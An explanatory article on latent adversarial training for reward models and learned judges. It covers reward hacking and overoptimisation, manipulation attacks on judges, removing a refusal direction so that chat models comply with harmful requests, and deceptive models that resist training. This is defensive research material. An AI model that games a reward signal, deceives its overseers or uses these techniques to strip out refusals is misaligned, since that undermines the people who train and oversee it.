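# Latent adversarial training of reward models and value judges

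## Learned judges, reward hacking and adversarial training

A learned judge is a model whose score or verdict on an output helps select or train another model. Developers of large language models use judges when no program can check the answer. A unit test can check whether code works, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most alignment work among the tasks with no exact checker. For these, the developer builds a judge and then trains a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that the judge scores highly.

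A learned judge predicts people's opinions imperfectly, and policies trained against it tend to produce outputs that score well without being good. An exploit is an output, or kind of output, that the judge scores too highly. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is one possible remedy. It trains a model to behave correctly while an adversary perturbs the model's internal activations. Researchers have tested LAT mostly on chat models that should refuse harmful requests. Applying it to judges requires some understanding of how they work and fail.

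### Reward models

A reward model is a judge that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard way to train one in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a chosen response and a rejected one.

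The pairs train the model through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Write r for the reward model's score. The probability that the chosen response wins is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

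If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the formula gives the chosen response a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this brings the model's win probabilities into line with the rates at which people prefer one response to another.

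The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

Human labels are also noisy. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training labels, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. These accuracies are respectable given how often people disagree. However, most of the comparison data came from models trained to imitate human demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence of how a reward model scores the stranger responses that a policy may produce later.

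### Generative judges and value judges

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words or as a verdict token. Some developers prompt an existing chat model to compare two responses, while others train the judge. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. The judge receives the prompt and two responses, A and B, and training raises the probability it gives to the letter of the response that people chose. Many such judges write an analysis before the letter.

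Policy training needs a numerical reward, and developers can get one from a judge in several ways. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a reward equal to the log-probability of the verdict token. Developers can also ask the judge for a rating directly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), policies trained on ratings from 0 to 10 did better than policies trained on true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 matched comparisons, partly because true/false verdicts often give different responses the same reward.

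*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a written analysis is easier to inspect than a bare score, which doesn't explain why one response won. But a judge that writes an analysis can still be easy to fool. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites work showing that generative judges are overconfident, that their verdicts change with the order of the options, and that a single token can sometimes deceive them. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences across 13 models. Judges could be manipulated both when they scored one response and when they compared two, and no defence was best on all three of robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost.

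A value judge predicts what people would approve of, in some versions after reflection and with better information. Either a reward model or a generative judge can do this, but the labels are harder to get. The InstructGPT rankings record what about 40 contractors preferred at the time. Recording what the same people would approve of after long reflection would require them to actually do the reflecting. If a reader approves of a flattering response but would no longer approve after checking the facts, ordinary preference labels would still count the response as a success.

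### Training a policy against a judge

Reinforcement learning is the main way to train a policy against a judge. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Developers usually add a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. The policy then maximises the average of

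r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is computed by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, then averaging over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how far it can move to increase reward. One purpose of the penalty, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is to keep the policy's responses near the samples that the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

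A reward model can learn to favour long responses even when the extra length adds nothing useful. Suppose human raters like thorough answers, which tend to be long. Length then helps predict the labels, so the reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding it. This does little harm on ordinary responses, where length and thoroughness go together, but a policy can lengthen any answer with repetition and needless caveats. Padding raises the score, so the training algorithm makes it more likely, and the answers get worse. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and they speak of over-optimisation when further training against the judge lowers true quality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* includes length among the misleading features it attributes to Bradley-Terry reward models.

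Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

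With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, and further optimisation lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues also considered whether noise alone could explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would lag behind the smaller model's score but never decline. So either the noise had a different distribution or the smaller models' errors were more systematic.

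In the same experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

More labels do help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

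s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, the labels have no more gain to offer. Doubling the largest gain that the labels can support takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, if one ignores the constants.

The setting is artificial because a label on one response gives no information about responses outside the comparison data, whereas real reward models generalise. Even so, results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly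 than the exact form of the curve.

### Inside the network

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Activations, also called latents or hidden states, are the vectors that the network computes between its input and its output.

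An ordinary language model and a generative judge both convert the last of these vectors into probabilities for the next token. A reward model instead uses a linear layer to turn the vector at the last token into a single score. Because the two kinds of judge share nearly all of their architecture, a training method that works on activations could apply to either.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training grew up around image classifiers, which can misread a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as a min-max problem:

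min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the set of network parameters and L is the loss. The perturbation δ must come from an allowed set S, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation.

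The inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the allowed set and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each number in the input. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads outside the allowed set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. It repeats this for several rounds, and the network then trains on the perturbed input with the original, correct label.

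The search might miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on a harder set of small photographs. A low worst-case loss means that no perturbation in the set S fools the network, but it doesn't guarantee anything about changes outside S.

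Tokens are discrete, so researchers can't change them slightly, but they can perturb the embeddings instead. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) do this for reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using one PGD step inside a ball of radius ε around the embeddings. They also observe that judges have a clear test of failure, because an attack succeeds if a rejected response ends up with a higher score than the chosen one. They describe the policy as an adaptive adversary, since its training searches for responses that the reward model overrates.

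### Exploits without examples

A padded answer may be hundreds of tokens longer than the original, which puts it well outside any small ball around the original's embeddings. Training a judge directly against padding requires padded answers with correct labels, so someone has to find the exploit first.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues (2018) froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score collapsed. People can correct such loopholes as the agent finds them by giving new feedback during training, but Leike and colleagues noted that this feedback only responds to outcomes that have already happened. They wanted reward models to be accurate on behaviour that no agent had yet tried.

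Among other things, Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model. People would review the failures and add them to the training data. They warned that even if this worked, it might require too much data to be practical. Adv-RM, a more recent method, trains a policy to produce low-quality responses that the reward model scores highly, then trains the reward model on them.

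A search of this kind yields training examples only of the exploits it finds, and it is hard to know how many remain after a thorough search. A more capable policy might find exploits that a weaker one missed, although Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between the two scores for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They compared only those two sizes, both small by current standards.

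Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for attacks in a judge's activations instead of in text. The adversary does not have to write a response that produces a given internal state, so it may reach states that an undiscovered exploit would cause. It may also reach states that no text could cause, and training against those could be wasted effort. It is still an open question whether perturbing a judge's activations can substitute for training on examples of exploits that nobody has found.

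## How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) keeps the min-max structure of ordinary adversarial training but perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. The developer picks a layer and divides the model there. The lower part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the upper part, g, turns those activations into the output, so the whole model computes g(f(x)). With a perturbation δ, ordinary adversarial training computes g(f(x + δ)), while LAT computes g(f(x) + δ).

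In a language model, f(x) contains one vector for each token. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a 50-token prompt produces 204,800 activations at every layer, and δ can change all of them. Unlike tokens, activations vary continuously, so the developer can use gradients to search for a damaging δ.

### Untargeted and targeted objectives

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted objective:

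min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

As before, y is the correct output, L is the loss and θ is the set of weights, here those of both f and g. The size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is usually its Euclidean length, and the perturbation bound ε caps it. The inner adversary is the optimisation over δ.

Casper and colleagues use the activation perturbations as a stand-in for inputs that developers have failed to foresee. They don't assume that an attacker can edit a deployed model's activations.

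If the correct output is a refusal, an untargeted adversary succeeds whenever the model stops refusing, even if the model then writes gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, proposed a targeted version in which the developer also supplies a bad output, ỹ. The inner problem becomes

min over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

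A low loss on ỹ means the bad output is likely, so this search pushes the model towards one particular failure. In the outer problem, the weights still learn to produce y under the perturbation.

Targeted LAT needs more data. For their work on harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues assembled triples of a request, a refusal and a compliant answer. The developer must know what the failure looks like but doesn't need to know which input would cause it.

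Their adversary pushed towards the compliant answer and away from the refusal at the same time. Write P(good) and P(bad) for the probabilities that the perturbed model gives to the two completions. The adversary minimised

−log P(bad) − log(1 − P(good)),

and the model then trained on the same expression with "good" and "bad" swapped.

The researchers also built a version based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Its adversary minimises the DPO loss with the labels of each pair reversed. DPO's loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry loss, so this version is the closest to reward model training.

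### Origins in image classification

Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2018) perturbed intermediate activations during training to help networks generalise. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, then found that classifiers trained to withstand changes to pixels were still vulnerable to small changes in their inner layers. They fine-tuned these classifiers on a weighted sum of two losses, one under a pixel attack and one under an attack on a chosen layer, and called the technique latent adversarial training (LAT). Their goal was still to protect against small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues later used LAT to defend against failures that developers had not identified.

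### One training step

Most versions of LAT find the perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used on images. One step of targeted LAT on a chat model goes roughly as follows.

1. **Forward pass.** Run f on a batch of harmful requests to get their activations.
2. **Random start.** Choose a random δ inside the bound, the usual starting point for PGD.
3. **Gradient.** Run g on f(x) + δ and compute the adversary's loss. Holding the weights fixed, compute how this loss changes with each entry of δ, then move δ in the direction that lowers it. An untargeted adversary would instead move δ in the direction that raises the loss on the correct output.
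4. **Projection.** If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it until its length is ε. Repeat the gradient and projection steps for several rounds.
5. **Loss under the perturbation.** Hold δ fixed and compute the loss on the correct output, which is the refusal.
6. **Benign term and weight update.** Add a loss on ordinary conversations with no perturbation, then update the weights to reduce the total.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a layer has only two activations, (2, −1), and an untargeted search starts from δ = 0. Suppose also that the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A step of size 1 along the gradient gives δ = (0.6, 0.8). If ε = 0.5, this is twice the permitted length, so projection halves it to δ = (0.3, 0.4). The upper part of the model now receives (2.3, −0.6).

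Multiplying the gradient by the perturbation entry by entry and adding the results gives the approximate rise in loss. With a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) raises the loss by about 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The perturbation (0.4, −0.3) has the same length but raises it by about 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0. With thousands of activations, nearly all random perturbations of this length barely change the loss. Casper and colleagues therefore included random perturbations of the same size as a control, to separate the effect of searching for a perturbation that raises the loss from the effect of adding noise.

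A targeted adversary steps against the gradient to lower the loss on the bad output. If that gradient were (0.6, 0.8), a step of length 0.5 would give δ = (−0.3, −0.4) and lower the loss by about 0.5.

Without the benign term, a model could satisfy the loss on harmful requests by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of this term. One trains the model to reproduce good answers to harmless prompts. The other penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the trained model's predictions on those prompts, much as policy training penalises drift from the starting model. The KL version generally gave better results. They also reported that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and handling numerical errors were key to stable training.

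### Choosing where to perturb

A perturbation at layer 4 of a 32-layer model passes through 28 more layers that can learn to correct it, while one at layer 30 passes through only two. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and settled on fairly early ones for language models: layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. To compare layers fairly in the classifier, they set ε to a fixed proportion of the size of the activations at each layer. In the chat model, perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the vectors inside the attention mechanism.

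Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results by perturbing several layers at once. They settled on four layers spread evenly through the network, such as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 for harmful requests, or 4, 12, 20 and 28 for removing planted triggers. The inner adversary optimises the four perturbations together, but each has its own ε.

They made an exception when they combined LAT with RMU, a method that removes hazardous knowledge by training a model to scramble its activations at one layer. Attacking the layer immediately before the scrambled one worked best. When they attacked one layer earlier, they had to use a smaller ε. Otherwise the adversary stopped the model from unlearning at all, so an inner adversary can evidently be too strong for training to make progress.

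The developer must also choose which token positions to perturb. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt, because the adversary and the model train on different completions. A perturbation fitted to the tokens of a harmful answer would have no natural counterpart in a refusal. This reason doesn't directly apply to a judge, which reads the finished response as part of its input.

### Choosing how far to perturb

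The usual bound on Euclidean length treats all activations alike, although some vary far more than others. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 from input to input and another by 0.1. A change of 1 is routine for the first and ten times the normal variation for the second, but both changes count equally toward the limit ε.

Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance to correct for this. They multiplied each entry of the perturbation by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation within the batch, with a floor so that no entry became too small. Activations that normally vary more could then move further. They found no clear difference in results between the normalised and plain distances.

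Sheshadri and colleagues tested a more elaborate correction in an experiment that trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to convert the activations to coordinates with equal variation. They bounded the perturbation in those coordinates and then converted it back. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. However, they also added a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, so the change in how distance was measured may not explain the result.

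As a second restriction, Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum values they observed among unperturbed activations in the same batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant parts of activation space. Clipping is a loose restriction because values that are ordinary on their own may never occur together. If two activations always rise and fall together, for instance, clipping still lets the adversary push one to its maximum and the other to its minimum.

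Researchers usually choose ε by trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over values in every experiment, and Casper and colleagues write that the perturbation size is difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way. For images, Kumari and colleagues instead attacked the pixels, measured how far the activations at each layer moved on average, and set ε in proportion. This ties the bound to changes that real inputs cause, but it requires attacks to measure. Exploits that nobody has found can't be measured, and a bound based on known exploits could be too small to cover them.

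### Perturbing the embeddings

The simplest variant perturbs the token embeddings, before the first layer. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* because searching for harmful strings of actual tokens at every training step takes a lot of compute. They report that attacking the embeddings is orders of magnitude more efficient.

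The CAT algorithm combines a loss under embedding attacks with a loss on ordinary data that keeps the model useful. A second algorithm, CAPO, adapts a method for training on preference pairs and doesn't need the ordinary data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, that adds some attacks on actual tokens while keeping the running time comparable.

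Training can combine embedding attacks with attacks on deeper layers. For harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues added their four-layer perturbations to a model already being trained against perturbed embeddings.

### Removing a refusal direction

Some variants use a known direction in activation space instead of searching for one with gradients. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction controls whether a chat model refuses. They found it by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

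Ablating a direction removes the part of the activations that lies along it. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1), the activations extend 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction. Ablation needs no ε, because the size of the change depends on how far the activations extend along the direction.

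Lei Yu and colleagues turned ablation into a training method called ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). The model learns to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. Training can shift this direction, so the researchers recomputed it every four steps from 32 sampled harmful and harmless instructions.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie and colleagues instead used a fixed refusal direction for their method, DeepRefusal. They had tried updating the direction during fine-tuning but found this very unstable, so they computed one in advance and ablated it at randomly chosen layers and token positions. Adding the direction had to trigger refusals even on harmless prompts, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones. Fixing the direction keeps training stable, but the model may learn to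 encode refusal along another direction. Removing the old one would then no longer simulate a successful attack.

Both methods avoid an expensive search, but they can only remove a direction that somebody has found.

### Varying the prompts

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Chengzhi Hu and colleagues changed the inputs as well as the perturbations. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually restoring corrupted tokens, to sample a wide range of prompts that could lead to harmful answers. It then applies continuous adversarial training to those prompts. They reason that a small dataset of blunt harmful requests covers little of what users might write, however thoroughly an adversary perturbs each one.

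### Searching without a target

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that DAT and targeted LAT both steer towards fixed harmful completions, so the model keeps training against similar failures. Real attacks can instead elicit role-play, code or answers in another language. Their method searches for many perturbations at once, without giving the adversary an example of a bad output.

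Each round starts with K random directions, v₁ to v_K, each of length 1. The algorithm adds one direction at a time, multiplied by a fixed strength λ, to the activations of every token at an early layer. It then measures the resulting shift in the activations at a deeper layer and averages it over a batch of harmful prompts. The K average shifts, one per direction, become the columns of a matrix C, and the inner adversary adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of C.

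The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend, taken together, along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose C has two columns of length 1:

- If the columns point the same way, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is about 1.41.
- If the columns are perpendicular, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the nuclear norm is 2.

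Doubling the length of both columns doubles the norm in either case. The adversary can therefore increase its objective by making the shifts larger or by pointing them in more varied directions. Before doubling, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, equals √2 in both cases, so using it would reward only larger shifts.

Because the shifts are averaged over prompts, a direction must also have a consistent effect across prompts to produce a long column. If it shifts one prompt's activations by (1, 0) and another's by (−1, 0), the average is zero. If it shifts both by (1, 0), the average is also (1, 0).

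Chen and colleagues also show that a gradient step taken directly on C adds the same amount to every non-zero singular value. Singular values of 10 and 1 might become 11 and 2, so the smaller one grows proportionally more. But the real algorithm can change C only indirectly, by adjusting the early-layer directions and passing them through the network, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the shifts will spread out.

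Chen and colleagues traced 64 directions at ten points during optimisation, which made the directions much more effective while preserving most of their variety. The effective rank, which roughly counts how many of the directions are independent, began at 55, fell to 22 after the first update, then rose and stayed between about 39 and 46. Over the same period, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% to 67%. The random directions at the start were more varied than the optimised ones, but most of them failed to change the model's behaviour.

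The objective rewards any large, consistent shift, whether or not it leads to harm. It produces harmful outputs because the batch contains requests that the model normally refuses, so a strong shift tends to move the model away from refusal.

Training then updates the weights using two losses. On harmful prompts, the model learns to refuse under every learned direction. On harmless prompts, a KL term keeps its predictions close to those of the original model. The perturbation stays on for this term, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues switched it off. The model therefore learns to answer harmless prompts normally even when its activations are perturbed.

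In the main experiments, the algorithm applied the directions at layer 10 and measured the shifts at layer 20. Each search took ten steps on eight harmful prompts. The strength λ was 1.5 for two of the models and 15 for the third, although all three were similar in size. In the researchers' timings, producing all 64 directions took about as long as producing one perturbation with targeted LAT, but it needed roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

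In an earlier paper from the same group, *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead enforced variety with an explicit penalty for directions that were not perpendicular. They also left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a small separate network that pushed suspect activations towards refusal while the model ran.

The newer method still adds linear perturbations to existing activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, even with many directions, the method reaches only activations near the starting ones, and that the activations real attacks produce probably lie on a curved surface that linear perturbations can't fully capture.

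## Theory: when perturbed activations cover exploits nobody has found

The theoretical case for latent adversarial training (LAT) starts from the fact that every input, including inputs nobody has tried, produces activations. If a model behaves well throughout a region of activation space, it behaves well on every input whose activations fall inside that region. The argument grew out of the broader problem of stopping a model from failing badly on inputs its developers can't construct.

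### Replacing inputs with descriptions

A model that passes every test in training may still fail later. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, estimates the risk with a simple probability model. Let p be the unknown chance that the model behaves acceptably on any one input, and treat every value of p as equally likely at the start. After n acceptable results in training, the chance of at least one failure on the next m inputs works out at

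m / (n + m + 1).

After 10,000 successes, the chance of a failure is about 1% in the next 100 inputs but about 50% in the next 10,000. The formula also assumes the later inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A policy trained against a judge breaks this assumption, because its training moves it towards responses the judge overrates.

Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause these failures, but some are too hard to construct. Hubinger gives an example from Paul Christiano. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number whose two prime factors nobody had published. The adversary can't write such an input without factoring the number. But if someone publishes the factors after deployment, the model could come across them. The same difficulty arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to satisfy.

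*Worst-case guarantees* (Christiano, 2019) proposes a remedy that Hubinger develops. The adversary may describe an input instead of supplying it. This description is called a pseudo-input, and in the RSA case it could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, then assesses whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description.

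This is a relaxation of the adversary's task, because the adversary no longer has to produce a real input. Christiano set two requirements for it:

- The model must still find it easy enough to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

The two requirements are in tension. If the adversary could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", no model could pass. Christiano wanted to rule out such descriptions. Hubinger instead weighted each description by the probability that an input in deployment would fit it, so a description that no input could fit would get zero weight.

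Both were trying to prevent unacceptable behaviour, which by their definition excludes honest mistakes. An exploit usually succeeds because the judge makes an ordinary error, so training a judge to have no exploits is harder than the problem they set out to solve.

### Searching the activations directly

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) presents LAT as a form of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's activations instead of supplying a description. Jermyn calls the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon receives the input, the activations and the planned output, then looks for a change to the activations that raises the loss. It could follow the gradient, or try random changes and use the resulting losses to guide its search.

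In the RSA example, the model must compute somewhere whether its input contains the factors. The adversary can't factor the number, but it can change the activations that hold the result of the check. The model then behaves badly during training, where the loss can correct it.

An adversary with too much freedom would always succeed. Jermyn points out that an adversary that can change the final layer at will can make a language model output any word. Jermyn suggests keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of the changes. Developers could start with tight limits and loosen them as the model improves. Casper and colleagues also limited the size of the changes, but let the adversary change every activation at the chosen layer.

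### Conditions for coverage

A precise version of the argument uses f for the layers below the perturbation and g for those above it, as before. Let x* be an exploit that nobody has found. LAT covers x* if some training example x meets three conditions:

1. The activations f(x*) lie within a distance ε of f(x).
2. The correct output is the same for x* and x. Call it y.
3. After training, g produces y from every set of activations within ε of f(x).

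To prove this, let δ* = f(x*) − f(x). By the first condition, δ* has norm at most ε, so by the third condition, g outputs y on f(x) + δ*. Since f(x) + δ* = f(x*), the model outputs y on the exploit x*, and y is the correct output by the second condition.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a training example sits at (2, −1), and ε is 0.5. An exploit at (2.3, −0.6) is exactly 0.5 away, so it meets the first condition. An exploit at (2.6, −0.2) is 1 away. The model might still handle it correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

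LAT is attractive because the proof doesn't require knowing the exploit x*. But researchers can't check the proof's conditions for an unknown exploit, so they test LAT on planted triggers and on attacks they withheld from training. The conditions must also hold for the final model. Training changes f as well as g, so a perturbation that matched an exploit's activations early in training may no longer match them later.

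The second condition is likely to hold for a chat model that should refuse harmful requests, since rephrasing a harmful request doesn't make it harmless. It is less likely to hold for a judge, because the judge's correct output can change when the response changes.

### Exploits far from the training data

Casper and colleagues give a reason to expect the first condition to hold more often inside a network than at its input. Across its layers, a model develops more compressed, abstract and structured representations of concepts. Two texts that share few words but mean much the same thing might therefore have similar activations. The researchers hypothesise that failures that are hard to trigger through inputs may be easier to trigger through activations.

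This reasoning seems to support perturbing deep layers, where a model has had more opportunity to compress its input. But Casper and colleagues settled on early layers for their language models, so compression can't be the only consideration.

Distances can also be large when each activation changes very little. If an exploit shifts each of the 204,800 activations of a 50-token prompt by 0.01, the total distance is 0.01 × √204,800, or about 4.5. With ε set to 1, the exploit would lie well outside the ball.

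Raising ε helps only up to a point. Suppose two training examples have different correct outputs and their activations are 1 apart. If ε is greater than 0.5, the balls around them overlap, and no model can give the correct output throughout both. To satisfy the third condition for every training example, ε can't exceed half the distance between the closest pair of examples with different correct outputs. An exploit unlike anything in the training data could easily be further away than that.

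More varied training examples would widen coverage without a larger ε. This is one way to understand DAT, Hu and colleagues' method, which generates a wide range of harmful prompts before perturbing them. But for a judge, the developer would still need to generate examples near the responses that a future policy will find.

### What a gradient search can miss

The third condition applies to every point in the ball, but the inner adversary tries only a few, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the highest loss in the ball. For example, a judge might choose between two verdicts, with a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct one. It favours the correct verdict when this loss is below about 0.69. If the search finds a maximum loss of 0.3, the true maximum could still be above 0.69, which would mean that the judge favours the wrong verdict somewhere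 in the ball.

Fast searches depend on an additional approximation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains that single-step methods maximise a linear approximation of the loss. They treat the loss as a straight slope, although it is actually curved.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose δ can take any value from −1 to 1 and the loss is

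L(δ) = 1 + 0.2δ − δ³.

At δ = 0 the slope is 0.2, so the linear approximation puts the highest loss at δ = 1 and predicts a value of 1.2. The actual loss there is 0.2. A search that starts at 0 and takes many small steps does better, but stops near δ = 0.26, where the loss is about 1.03. The true maximum is 1.8, at δ = −1.

Starting from random points would help, because small steps from a random start have about a 37% chance of reaching the true maximum in this example. But with hundreds of thousands of activations, random starts can sample only a tiny part of the ball. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated searches on images ended at similar losses, which suggests that local maxima weren't a serious problem there. They changed pixels in image classifiers, so their results don't establish whether local maxima are a problem for activations in a language model. The embedding attack that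 Tamber and colleagues used on reward models takes only one gradient step, so it relies more heavily on the linear approximation.

A search can prove that the model fails at a particular point, but if it finds no failure, the model may still fail at points the search didn't try. Formal verification can prove an upper bound on the loss, but it is very difficult for large networks.

Jermyn argued that an adversary with direct access to activations has a much easier job than one that has to search for inputs. In an unanswered comment on the post, Zeyu Qin objected that selectively modifying the inner state is no easier than finding adversarial inputs.

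Jermyn's claim has some support for text, because gradient methods work on activations but not directly on discrete tokens. The advantage is less obvious for images, since pixels are close to continuous and gradient methods work on them too. Even for text, it is easier to find some perturbation that raises the loss than to find the one a particular exploit would cause, and the model has to be correct at that one for the exploit to be covered.

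### Making activations harder to attack

Training could also defeat the inner adversary without fixing the underlying error. Jermyn describes a model whose computations are effectively encrypted, so that changing its activations doesn't reliably control its output. Jermyn considers this unlikely for models that aren't actively trying to deceive people, because researchers have found rich conceptual structure inside many kinds of model. But Jermyn thinks LAT can't make a model safe once it is robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use LAT from the beginning.

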